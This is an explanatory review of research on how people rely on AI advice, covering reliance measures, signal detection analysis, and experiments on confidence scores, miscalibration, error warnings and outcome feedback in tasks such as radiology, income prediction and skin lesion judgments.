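# Confidence displays, cognitive forcing and feedback: do they help people rely on AI only when it is right?

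## What it means to rely on AI only when it is right

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision. Some doctors, judges, lenders and recruiters already work this way, partly because someone has to answer for the result and partly in the hope that a human will catch the system's mistakes. Suppose a dermatologist looks at a photograph of a mole and thinks it is harmless, but the software labels it malignant. If the software is right and the dermatologist sticks with the first opinion, a cancer goes untreated. If the software is wrong and the dermatologist defers to it, the patient has unnecessary surgery. The dermatologist should defer only when the software is right, but nobody can tell whether it is when the decision has to be made.

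Designers have tried to help people rely on AI only when it is right by changing what people see, or when they see it. Such a change may help people tell right advice from wrong, or it may only make them follow all advice less (or more). These effects are easy to confuse because people can accept fewer AI mistakes either by judging the advice better or by following less of it.

### Reliance, trust and the two errors

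Reliance means following the AI's advice in one's final decision. Advice is either right or wrong, and a person either follows it or overrules it, so there are four possible outcomes. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) bases its analysis on these four outcomes. Following wrong advice is overreliance, and overruling or ignoring right advice is underreliance. Calibrated reliance, which most papers call "appropriate reliance", means following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

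Definitions of "overreliance" and "underreliance" vary. Schoeffer and colleagues apply the terms to a person's overall rate of following advice, so someone who follows 90% of the advice from a system that is right 70% of the time overrelies in their sense. But a person who follows exactly 70% of that advice can still follow wrong advice and reject correct advice, so it is safer to use the terms only for single decisions.

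Trust is an attitude, which *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, whereas reliance is what people do. A hurried clinician may follow software that she distrusts, and a confident one may ignore software that she rates highly. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that trust ratings cannot be used to tell whether people rely on the right advice. So if people report more or less trust after using a tool, that is not evidence about their decisions.

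### How researchers measure reliance

The usual experiment comes from psychology, where researchers call it the judge-advisor system. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) describes how a participant (the judge) estimates some quantity, such as the distance between two cities, then sees an adviser's estimate and may revise their own. AI researchers use the same three steps, with a model as the adviser. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected a first judgment, showed the AI's advice and then asked for a final judgment.

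When the answers are categories, the simplest measure of reliance is agreement, the share of final decisions that match the AI's. Agreement can overstate the advice's influence because it counts cases in which the person would have given the same answer anyway. The switch rate avoids this by counting only decisions in which the person and the AI disagreed at first. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines it as the share of those decisions in which the person changed to the AI's answer. Suppose a person and an AI agree from the start on 70 of 100 cases, and the person then switches to the AI's answer on 12 of the remaining 30. Agreement is 82%, which suggests heavy reliance, but the advice changed only 12 answers, and the switch rate is 40%.

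For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it fully. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, give the example of a judge who first estimates 150, receives advice of 163 and settles on 155. The judge has moved 5 of the 13 points toward the advice, a weight of 0.38. This is close to the average of 0.37 that Bailey and colleagues found, across 129 datasets with about 17,000 participants, when experimenters described the adviser neutrally. The average was 0.48 when the description suggested high quality and 0.32 when it suggested low quality. People therefore do respond to an adviser's reputation, although the low-quality description lowered the average by only 0.05 from neutral.

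None of these measures takes the correct answer into account, so they can't show whether people switch in the right cases. Researchers therefore also split the disagreements by who was right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) divides them into four groups, according to whether the advice or the person's first judgment was right and whether the person switched. Switching is correct when the first judgment was wrong and the advice right, and an error when the reverse is true. This division yields two rates: how often people adopt correct advice that contradicts their first judgment, and how often they reject incorrect advice that does.

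Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people who answer before seeing the advice may anchor on their first answer, and that in many real decisions people make no independent first judgment because the advice is on the screen from the start. Asking people to judge first is also one of the tools that researchers want to test, so the standard experiment includes a possible remedy in the way it measures reliance. Researchers can instead show the case and the advice together and compare groups of people, but then they cannot directly see who changed their mind.

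### Telling right advice from wrong

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, calculated both rates for 10 datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions. These included dermatologists' judgments of skin lesions and laypeople's attempts to spot faked videos. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it disagreed with people's own judgment, they adopted its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and rejected it in 80% of the cases where it was wrong.

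People rejected 80% of the wrong advice that contradicted them, but this does not show that they were good at catching errors, because they also rejected 66% of the right advice that contradicted them. They mostly kept their own answer whatever the AI recommended, and were only 14 percentage points more likely to reject advice when it was wrong. Berger and colleagues conclude that people used the advice too little and could not separate good advice from bad well enough.

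Those are two distinct faults, and signal detection theory, a method for studying how people pick out a signal from noise, gives each its own number. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, brought the theory to the human oversight of AI. Let H be the share of right advice that a person follows and F the share of wrong advice that they follow. The formulas, in the form that Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, use, are

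d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

where Z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. The first number, d′, measures discrimination: how well the person separates right advice from wrong. It is zero for someone who follows both equally often. The second, c, is the threshold for following anything. A low c belongs to a person who follows readily, a high c to a sceptic. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) draws much the same line by another route, defining reliance as the probability of following the AI and counting separately the losses that come from failing to tell cases apart.

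The invented numbers below show why the distinction matters. In this example, there are two possible answers and the AI is right 75% of the time.

| | Right advice followed (H) | Wrong advice followed (F) | d′ | c | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 90% | 60% | 1.03 | −0.77 | 77.5% |
| Tool A | 78% | 40% | 1.03 | −0.26 | 73.5% |
| Tool B | 90% | 40% | 1.53 | −0.51 | 82.5% |

Both tools cut overreliance from 60% to 40%, so they would look equally good in an experiment that measured only overreliance. But only tool B helps people recognize which advice is bad. Tool A leaves discrimination unchanged and makes people warier of all advice, and they end up less accurate than they were without it.

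Real experiments show the same pattern, sometimes with reliance increasing. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI that drew on both photographs and technical specifications. Some participants could see the AI's separate assessment of each source. When the two assessments agreed, these participants followed the advice more, although the experimenters had set the AI to be right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. Seeing a disagreement did not change their decisions, so the extra information made people rely on the AI more without helping them find its errors.

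Measuring accuracy alone can miss such a shift. In Benk and Miller's experiment, 290 people judged whether a set of words contained a given theme, some with an AI recommendation and some without. Here d′ and c describe how people judged the themes, not how they judged the advice. Every version of the interface that included a recommendation lowered c, the amount of evidence people needed before they answered yes. Neither d′ nor overall accuracy differed significantly between the groups, so people made about as many mistakes with a recommendation as without one, but the mix of mistakes was different.

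### What a tool gains and what it costs

The effect of any tool on final accuracy comes down to a short formula. Let a be the AI's accuracy, R the share of final answers that are right when the AI is right, and W the share that are right when the AI is wrong. Then final accuracy A is

A = aR + (1 − a)W

The first term covers cases where the AI was right and the person kept its answer, and the second covers cases where the AI was wrong but the person found the right answer anyway. When there are only two possible answers, R is the share of right advice that people follow, and W is the share of wrong advice that they overrule. When there are more than two, W is harder to raise because a person can reject a wrong answer and replace it with another wrong one.

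Schoeffer and colleagues work through a case with ten two-way decisions and an AI that gets seven right. A person follows the advice seven times and overrules it three times. If the three overruled are the AI's three mistakes, the person scores 100%. If all three were right advice, the score is 40%. If the person cannot tell the difference and chooses at random, they can expect to follow 70% of the right advice (R = 0.7) and overrule 30% of the wrong advice (W = 0.3), for an expected score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. Following all the advice would have scored 70%. When people cannot tell right advice from wrong, making them more sceptical does harm if the AI does better than chance, because each extra refusal lowers their expected accuracy.

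Opposite behaviours can also produce the same final accuracy. In another of their examples, people first follow a random half of the advice from the same 70% AI and score 50%. Two different interventions each raise the score to 60%. With the first, people follow only 30% of the advice, all of it right, so R is about 43% and W is 100%. With the second, they follow 90% of the advice and reject only right advice, so R is about 86% and W is zero. Reporting only the ten-point gain would miss that the first group now catches every AI error and the second catches none, which is a good reason for any study to report R and W separately.

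Most tools against overreliance aim to raise W, and most risk lowering R, because a person who hesitates over wrong advice will probably hesitate over some right advice too. The break-even condition is the point at which the gain and the loss cancel. Write ΔW for the rise in W and L for the fall in R. Accuracy changes by (1 − a)ΔW − aL, and setting that to zero gives

L = ΔW × (1 − a) / a

Suppose a tool raises W by 20 points, which would be a large effect. If the AI is right 75% of the time, the factor (1 − a)/a is one third, and a loss of about 6.7 points in R cancels the gain. Tool A in the table lost 12 points, which is why accuracy fell. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the factor is 1/19, and a loss of about 1.1 points cancels the gain. Right advice is then nineteen times as common as wrong advice, so a small drop in how often people accept it can lower accuracy more than a large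 improvement in catching errors raises it.

This matters for interpreting experiments, because researchers choose how often the AI errs. Benk and Miller set their AI's accuracy at 70%, and Mishra and colleagues set theirs at 75%. A tool that improves people's decisions overall under those conditions could easily make them worse with an AI that is right 95% of the time, even if the tool changed people's behaviour in the same way.

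The condition treats all errors as equally bad. If following wrong advice does, say, five times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the tolerable loss in R is five times as large, and a tool that lowers accuracy may still be worth having. Anyone defending a tool on these grounds has to show how much harm each kind of error does in the particular job.

### Four tools and where they came from

A confidence score is the most direct attempt to improve discrimination, since it is supposed to show which of the AI's answers are likely to be wrong. To do this, the score has to be calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the system is right. If a system marks 200 skin lesions "80% confident", about 160 of those readings should be correct. If only 120 are, the score overstates the system's accuracy. A useful score also has to vary from case to case. A system that is right 75% of the time and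 prints "75%" beside every answer is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help a dermatologist decide which answers to doubt.

Researchers have tested four tools at length: showing the AI's confidence, making people record a judgment before they see the advice, delaying the advice, and telling people the right answer after they decide, which is called outcome feedback. Recording a judgment first and delaying the advice are forms of cognitive forcing, a step built into the decision that makes people think before they can accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) introduced cognitive forcing to AI-assisted decision-making.

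Work on confidence displays continues earlier research on automation, which studied operators who relied on a machine too much or refused to use it. Research on advice-taking contributed the judge-first procedure, in which people make their own judgment before seeing the advice. It also showed that people form a view of an adviser over repeated dealings, which gives some reason to expect that feedback would help. Cognitive forcing came from medicine, where many diagnostic errors stem from biased thinking rather than missing knowledge. Clinicians had already tried to interrupt biased thinking with checklists and "diagnostic time-outs."

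## A confidence percentage beside each prediction

A hospital that buys a diagnostic program may learn that it is right 80% of the time. That figure helps the hospital decide whether to use the program, but it doesn't show a doctor which answers are wrong. Most programs that sort cases into categories also compute a probability for each answer, and a designer can display it as a confidence score. If the scores are calibrated, the doctor can accept an answer marked 95% and look harder at one marked 55%.

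Experiments show the limits of telling people a model's overall accuracy. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) describes an earlier study by Lai and Tan in which people tried to detect deception with a model's help. Information about the model's accuracy made them accept more of its answers, both right and wrong. Their results still improved, but only because the model was right 87% of the time and people on their own 51%. People can also rely too little on a model after learning that its overall accuracy is good. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that an AI had been right about 76% of the time. Seeing its answers raised their accuracy from 37% to only 50%, far below the roughly 76% they could have expected from copying every answer.

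### Reliance followed the score, but accuracy did not improve

Zhang and colleagues tested whether people use confidence scores as intended. They recruited 72 people online and asked them to predict whether individuals in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each individual, such as age and occupation, and for each fact, how many in ten people who shared it earned more than that amount. These hints and 20 practice rounds with feedback brought participants fairly close to the model's accuracy. This matters because when a model is far more accurate than its users, anything that makes them follow it more will look like a success.

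Each participant then judged 40 cases. They made their own prediction, saw some information from the model, and chose which of the two predictions to submit, earning five cents for a right answer and losing two for a wrong one. Half of them saw a confidence score, worded as the number of times in ten that the model was right about similar people. Half saw the model's prediction, while the rest decided whether to use it without seeing it, which the researchers considered a stricter test of trust. Half were given a model without access to marital status, the most useful of the eight facts, and were told so. These three variations produced eight groups of nine people.

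Without a score, people switched to the model's answer about equally often whatever its confidence. Showing the score made them switch much more often when confidence was above 80%. It made little difference between 50% and 80%, although people seemed to follow the model slightly less when confidence was below 60%. The pattern was the same when they could not see the model's answer. People therefore used the score to tell cases apart, but mostly by accepting more of the confident answers. They hardly became more willing to reject the doubtful ones, and they switched more often overall.

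Seeing confidence scores did not significantly improve people's final accuracy. On their own, people were right 65% of the time and the model 75%. An experiment with such small groups could easily miss a modest gain, but Zhang and colleagues also give a reason to expect little or none. On high-confidence cases, people and the model mostly agreed, so switching to the model's prediction more often changed few answers. People were less accurate than the model at every confidence level, including the lowest, so relying on their own judgment in low-confidence cases would not have helped. Some participants knew the individual's marital status, which the model did not, but even they gained no clear advantage.

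### Why it matters whose mistakes overlap

An invented example shows how much this overlap matters. A model handles 200 cases with two possible answers each. It marks 100 of its answers "90%" and gets 90 of them right, and it marks the other 100 "60%" and gets 60 right. Working alone, Anna and Ben each get 130 of the 200 cases right, the 65% that Zhang and colleagues found. Anna struggles with the same cases as the model, while Ben struggles with different ones. Both accept every answer marked 90% and use their own judgment on the rest.

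| | Right on the 90% cases | Right on the 60% cases | Total accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 90 | 60 | 75% |
| Anna alone | 75 | 55 | 65% |
| Ben alone | 55 | 75 | 65% |
| Anna using the score | 90 | 55 | 72.5% |
| Ben using the score | 90 | 75 | 82.5% |

The score is perfectly calibrated and both people use it in the same way, but Anna ends up less accurate than the model alone and Ben much more accurate. Suppose that, on the cases marked 60%, their mistakes are unrelated to the model's. Anna then corrects 22 of the model's errors but changes 27 of its right answers to wrong ones, while Ben corrects 30 and changes 15. Anna would do better if she also accepted the answers marked 60%. A low score is a reason to overrule a model only for someone whose own accuracy on that kind of case is higher than the score.

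*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) measures the overlap with a quantity called excess joint error:

excess joint error = P(both wrong) − P(person wrong) × P(AI wrong)

The figure is zero when the two sets of errors are unrelated, positive when they overlap more than they would by chance, and negative when they overlap less. If mistakes are also unrelated within the 90% cases, Anna's figure is +1.5 percentage points and Ben's is −1.5. A negative figure may be hard to get in practice. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives how the errors of people and models must be related for the two together to do better than either alone. Current models did not naturally meet those conditions on a range of real-world forecasting benchmarks, and prompts designed to make their errors differ from people's had limited effect.

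Papantonis and Belle (2023), in *Why not both?*, adapted the income task, which reduced the overlap. They raised the threshold to $100,000 to allow for inflation and asked 112 people how sure they were of their own first answers. They also chose cases so that each combination of people's confidence and the model's appeared equally often. This time the groups that saw confidence scores did significantly better than the model's 75% accuracy, while the group that saw only its predictions did not. Accuracy improved most clearly when people were unsure and the model was confident, and barely changed when people were sure and the model wasn't.

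These results fit Zhang and colleagues' explanation, but they are weaker evidence that the score itself caused the improvement. Two of the three groups that saw scores were already more accurate than the others before they got any help, and the group that saw only predictions also improved on its first answers. Also, in an ordinary workload, nobody selects the cases so that the user and the model have trouble with different ones.

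### Radiologists who saw the AI's probabilities

Professionals should have more to add to an AI's predictions than laypeople guessing at incomes. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients at Stanford. The AI, an algorithm published in 2019, gave a probability for each condition rather than a yes or no. This number was both the advice and the confidence score, because a probability near 0% or 100% was a confident answer and one near 50% was an uncertain one.

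The radiologists assessed patients under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities as well, with the patient's clinical history as well, or with all three. Most of them, 159, assessed 60 patients, 15 under each condition, and never saw the same patient twice. Another 33 assessed the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget their earlier answers. The remaining 35 assessed 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. These repeated readings showed how the AI changed a radiologist's assessment of the same patient. Because many chest conditions have no definitive test, the researchers compared all readings with the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

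The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its probabilities did not make them more accurate on average. Their estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's, so they weren't ignoring it. They also spent about 4% longer on each patient when they saw the probabilities. By contrast, seeing the clinical history, which the AI was not given, brought the radiologists' estimates 4% closer to the specialists' opinion.

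The average combines two opposite effects. Radiologists were more accurate with the AI than without it when it gave a condition a probability close to zero, but less accurate when the probability was in the middle of the range. A radiologist who understood the score should have been able to ignore an uncertain prediction and do no worse than without the AI.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this by comparing the radiologists with an ideal reader who follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. In simplified form, their model is

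log odds with AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log odds without AI)

The odds are the chance that the patient has the condition divided by the chance that they do not. For the ideal reader, b and d are both 1, and the AI's evidence includes only what it adds to the reader's own information. The best fit for the radiologists was b = 0.26 and d = 0.87, meaning they gave the AI's evidence far too little weight compared with their own.

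The harm comes from the radiologists treating the AI's probability as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. They also gave the AI's probability too little weight, but that mistake alone would only have reduced the benefit. People who move in the right direction but not far enough don't end up with worse decisions than before.

In an invented example, 10% of patients have a certain condition. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and estimates a 40% chance of disease, while the AI gives 30%. Since that is three times the usual rate, the radiologist counts it as further evidence of disease. Even if the radiologist gives this evidence only about a quarter of its full weight, the estimate rises from 40% to 49%. But the AI's 30% probably reflects the same shadow, so it adds little new evidence and may even be a reason to lower the estimate. The real radiologists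 made this kind of error. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, they raised their estimates on average, but the ideal reader would have lowered them.

These two mistakes are inferred from the statistical model that best fit the data, and other habits of thought might produce similar numbers. The experiment also had no group of radiologists who saw the AI's answers without probabilities, so it cannot separate the effect of the probabilities from the effect of the advice. Still, the explanation agrees with the theory in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), which analyses people who ignore overlap between their own information and an AI's. With the AI's help, such people can outperform both the AI alone and themselves alone only if the overlap is not too large. When the overlap is moderate, a weak AI makes their judgments less accurate, and a very strong AI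 is more accurate without them.

Given how the radiologists behaved, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that the best policy would send most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist with AI help. Software would use the AI's confidence score to assign cases, so the radiologist would not have to interpret it. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the experimenters, has since argued for separate roles for AI and radiologists in an editorial with the physician Eric Topol, according to the Radiological Society of North America's news item *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*.

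### Percentages and frequencies

Perhaps people would use scores better if they found them easier to understand. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, asked 50 people with no training in skin cancer diagnosis to judge 15 images, three of which showed cancer, before and after seeing an AI's answer. The AI was right on 12 of the 15. Each participant saw its confidence in one of four ways, illustrated here for a single image:

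- no score at all
- the model's raw score, "AI Confidence: 82"
- a score adjusted to match the model's real accuracy, "AI Confidence: 72"
- the adjusted score as a frequency: out of 100 similar images, the AI would label 72 benign, and 51 of those 72 would really be benign

People who saw frequencies switched to the AI's answer more often when its confidence was higher, but among those who saw either kind of percentage, switching had no detectable relation to the score. The frequency group did not report understanding the AI's uncertainty any better, so the format seems to have changed their behavior but not how well they thought they understood it. Zhang and colleagues also expressed their scores as frequencies, which may be one reason their participants responded to the scores. But the format can't fully explain the differences between studies. Papantonis and Belle's participants reported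 relying more on confident predictions when they saw ordinary probabilities, and in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), an experiment on answering questions with AI help, confidence was not a strong predictor of switching.

None of the formats reduced overreliance. When the AI contradicted a correct first answer, people switched to the wrong answer 44% of the time with no score, 50% with the raw score, 61% with the adjusted percentage and 57% with the frequency. These differences were not statistically significant, but with only 18 to 24 such decisions in each group, the experiment could have detected only a very large effect.

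The scores may have given so little protection because the AI was confident in some of its mistakes. Its raw confidence on the three images it got wrong was 94%, 82% and 64%. Before they saw the AI's answer, 86% of participants had judged the first of these images correctly, and 74% the second. Participants who were right at first but trusted high scores, as the design encourages, would have switched to a wrong answer. This can happen even with calibrated scores, since one in ten answers marked 90% is wrong, and it happens more often when scores overstate a model's accuracy. Across all four groups, people's final answers were right 67% of the time, compared with 53% for their first answers and 80% for the AI's.

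### Stating the overall figure as a risk of error

A developer without reliable scores for individual answers can still choose how to word the AI's overall accuracy. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested two wordings with 175 students, who diagnosed an imaginary disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common in pictures of tissue. The AI's advice was wrong in 10 of 60 cases, always on pictures with 40% dark cells and 60% light. Before starting, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about its accuracy.

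On the pictures where the AI was wrong, the students' error rates were 13% in the "20% wrong" group, 20% in the "80% correct" group and 29% in the group that got no figure. The "20% wrong" group did significantly better than the group with no figure, but only in the second half of the trials with AI help. The two wordings did not differ significantly from each other, and earlier studies by Kim and Song, which Vicente and Matute cite, found no difference between them either. Vicente and Matute still conclude that emphasizing errors works better than emphasizing accuracy, which is a stronger claim than their data support.

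The students who read the error figure did not reject more good advice than the others, since all three groups made about equally few mistakes on pictures where the AI was right. They seem to have become better at telling good advice from bad rather than more distrustful in general, although the task made this unusually easy because anyone who looked carefully could see the right answer. The students who got no figure guessed the AI's error rate most accurately, at 22% when the true rate was 17%, but they followed its bad advice most often. The error figure may therefore have worked by prompting people to check the pictures, which would help much less with cases that people cannot judge for themselves.

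In a second experiment, with 198 people, Vicente and Matute replaced the figure with a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. While the AI was advising them, people who read the warning made errors on about 17% of the pictures the AI got wrong, compared with about 30% for those who didn't. When the researchers repeated the test with 243 people, the warning made no significant difference at that stage (the error rates were 32% and 35%). A group that worked without the AI got 4% of the same pictures wrong, so most of the other two groups' mistakes came from following advice they could have corrected by looking at the picture.

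## Confidence scores that misstate the AI's accuracy

Even calibrated scores have given people only modest help, and many AI systems don't produce calibrated scores. Modern neural networks tend to be overconfident, according to *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025). Other models are underconfident, meaning they are right more often than their scores suggest. Someone who trusts the scores will follow too much wrong advice from an overconfident AI and reject too much correct advice from an underconfident one. How much harm this does depends on whether people notice that the scores are inaccurate and can correct for it.

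### Measuring the error

To measure miscalibration, researchers group a model's answers by stated confidence. They compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right, then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The result is the expected calibration error:

expected calibration error = sum over groups of (group's share of all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

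Here is an invented overconfident model that answers 200 questions:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 80 | 80% | 15 points |
| 80% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 10 points |
| 60% | 40 | 22 | 55% | 5 points |

The groups contain 50%, 30% and 20% of the answers, so the error is 0.5 × 15 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 5, or 11.5 percentage points. The formula ignores the direction of each gap, so the figure alone doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. It also doesn't show how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. In this example, answers with higher scores are still right more often, and a user who knew the pattern could correct for it by reading 95% as 80%.

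Software can make the same correction before anyone sees the scores. Nizri and colleagues did this for a rain forecast and cut its calibration error from 8.9 points to 0.8. They then showed people either the original or the corrected forecasts and asked how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. People's answers correlated about as strongly with the original forecasts as with the corrected ones, and a second experiment on loan approvals gave a similar result. This is weak evidence that calibration doesn't matter, because the correlation can be high even if people react far too strongly or too weakly to every forecast.

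### Scores that are ten points off

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants chose a city, saw the AI's choice and its confidence, and gave a final answer. Everyone practised on ten photographs and then judged 30 more, without finding out which answers were right. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups, but its average confidence was 60% in one, 70% in another and 80% in the third. People working alone got about 65% of such photographs right.

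Li and colleagues ran a second experiment with another 126 people. They told participants at the start whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, gave the right answer after each practice photograph, and reported the AI's accuracy when practice ended. The table shows what participants did on the next 30 photographs.

| AI's average confidence | Told about calibration? | Switched to wrong advice | Did not switch to right advice | Gain in accuracy |
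|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No | 30% | 83% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | No | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | No | 41% | 73% | 7.2 points |
| 60% | Yes | 32% | 80% | 7.0 points |
| 70% | Yes | 29% | 73% | 12.5 points |
| 80% | Yes | 32% | 80% | 8.0 points |

The figures for how often people did not switch to the AI's answer when it was right seem to include cases where they had already chosen that answer, so the figures are useful mainly for comparing groups.

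In the first experiment, overconfident scores led people to accept more wrong advice but no more right advice, while underconfident scores led them to accept less right advice but no less wrong advice. The misleading scores therefore made people worse at telling right advice from wrong and lowered their accuracy by about five points.

Only 26% of people with the overconfident AI and 29% of those with the underconfident one identified the problem, and most thought the scores were fine. They had little chance of doing better, because the AI got seven of the ten practice photographs right, while scores averaging 80% would imply eight, and nobody told them which answers were right.

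With the extra information, about three quarters of participants recognized the problem, but their decisions did not improve much. Those with the overconfident AI accepted wrong advice less often, as intended, but they also accepted right advice less often, and their gain in accuracy was not significantly larger than in the first experiment. Those with the underconfident AI did not follow it more, although it was more accurate than its scores suggested.

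Li and colleagues found a likely reason in the trust ratings. People who learned that the scores were inaccurate also trusted the AI's answers less, although these were as accurate as the answers other participants saw. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge an AI as they would a colleague, taking overconfidence for arrogance and underconfidence for lack of skill. They are guessing, though. The experiment combined the warning with feedback, so it is unclear which of them lowered trust, and the comparison is between people recruited for two separate experiments. Even so, people who know that scores are too high still don't know which answers to reject.

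### High confidence in wrong answers

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), report a larger effect, but they define miscalibration differently. They had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers, before and after seeing advice from a simulated AI that was right half the time. The AI expressed high, medium or low confidence in each answer. The researchers called the AI's answer calibrated if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated if it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. After the advice, participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the eight puzzles with calibrated answers and by only 2 points on the seven with miscalibrated answers.

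No real system could meet this standard, because it would need to identify which of its answers were wrong. Even a calibrated AI gives some wrong answers with high confidence. Each participant also saw both kinds of puzzle in the same session, so nobody worked with a calibrated AI throughout. The experiment compares cases where the confidence label was a good guide with cases where it was a bad one.

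Read that way, it still shows that people respond strongly to the label. When the AI was right, people who had started with a wrong answer mostly kept it if the AI expressed low confidence and mostly switched if it expressed high confidence. High confidence also made people more likely to abandon a correct answer for a wrong one, though they still kept the correct answer more often than not. Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, so differences in difficulty may account for part of the gap between responses to high and low confidence.

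### How a few confident mistakes affect trust

People who discover that a confidence score has misled them may stop believing later scores that are accurate. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues studied this with a betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023). Participants saw 60 questions, each with an AI's answer and confidence score. For each question, they judged whether the answer was right, bet up to ten cents on their judgment, and found out whether they had won. The questions had fictional premises, so participants couldn't know or look up the answers and had to rely mainly on the confidence score.

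For most questions the score was a good guide, ranging from 45% to 85% when the AI was right and from 20% to 55% when it was wrong. One group saw only these ordinary questions. Another saw ten of them, then five wrong answers with confidence between 70% and 100%, then 45 more ordinary questions. After the five confident mistakes, people bet an estimated 1.4 cents less per question than before. A third group saw five right answers with very low confidence instead, which reduced bets less. From then on, people earned an average of 5.2 cents per question if they had seen only ordinary questions, 4.2 if they had seen the underconfident answers and 4.0 if they had seen the confident mistakes.

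Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied the number of confident mistakes:

| Confident mistakes | Earnings from question 19 on | Average bet after question 40 | Judgments right after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 207 cents | 6.8 cents | 92% |
| 1 | 188 cents | 6.4 cents | 88% |
| 3 | 193 cents | 5.9 cents | 82% |
| 5 | 158 cents | 5.3 cents | 90% |
| 7 | 147 cents | 5.5 cents | 86% |
| 9 | 118 cents | 5.8 cents | 84% |

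A single mistake had no significant effect on bets. By the last 20 questions, people who saw five mistakes could again tell right answers from wrong about as well as those who had never been misled, but they still bet less. A winning bet gained as much as a losing bet lost, so anyone who was right 90% of the time would have earned most, on average, by betting the full ten cents.

Confident mistakes in one subject also lowered bets in another. In another version of the game, which mixed trivia and mathematics questions, the confident mistakes occurred in only one subject. Bets fell by about 0.9 cents in that subject and by 0.5 cents in the other. It is unclear how long these effects last outside the laboratory, since the whole game took less than seven minutes on average.

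### Learning to reinterpret misleading scores

The five mistakes in the betting game were a brief exception to an otherwise reliable pattern, so participants could learn little from them. A consistent error might be easier to correct. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this with 200 people and 50 rounds of a simple task. In each round, participants watched coloured dots for a second, saw the AI's answer about which colour had more dots, with a confidence score, and judged whether the AI was right. They were then immediately told the correct answer. The numbers of dots were actually equal, so people could succeed only by learning what the confidence scores meant.

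The AI was right half the time. Each participant saw one of four kinds of confidence score. For each kind, the table gives the score above which the AI was more likely to be right than wrong.

| Scores | What the scores meant | Accuracy, first 10 rounds | Accuracy, last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Probably right above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Probably right above 75% | 55% | 87% |
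| Underconfident | Probably right above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Probably right below 50% | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for the AI's overconfidence or underconfidence and ended up as accurate as those shown standard confidence scores. Participants with the overconfident AI got better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, rather than just trusting it less. At first they accepted 62% of its wrong answers. By the end they accepted 19%, while the share of right answers they accepted had risen to 92%.

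Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula:

log odds that the AI is right = b + w × (log odds of its stated confidence)

Here b is the person's baseline trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to differences in its scores. After each round, the model adjusts both numbers in proportion to how surprising the outcome was. When the stated confidence is 50%, its log odds are zero, so b alone determines how people interpret the score. On average, participants began by treating a score of 50% as a roughly 65% chance that the AI was right. The fitted values imply that by the end, those with the overconfident AI treated the same score as about a 13% chance, and those with the underconfident AI treated it as about a 92% chance.

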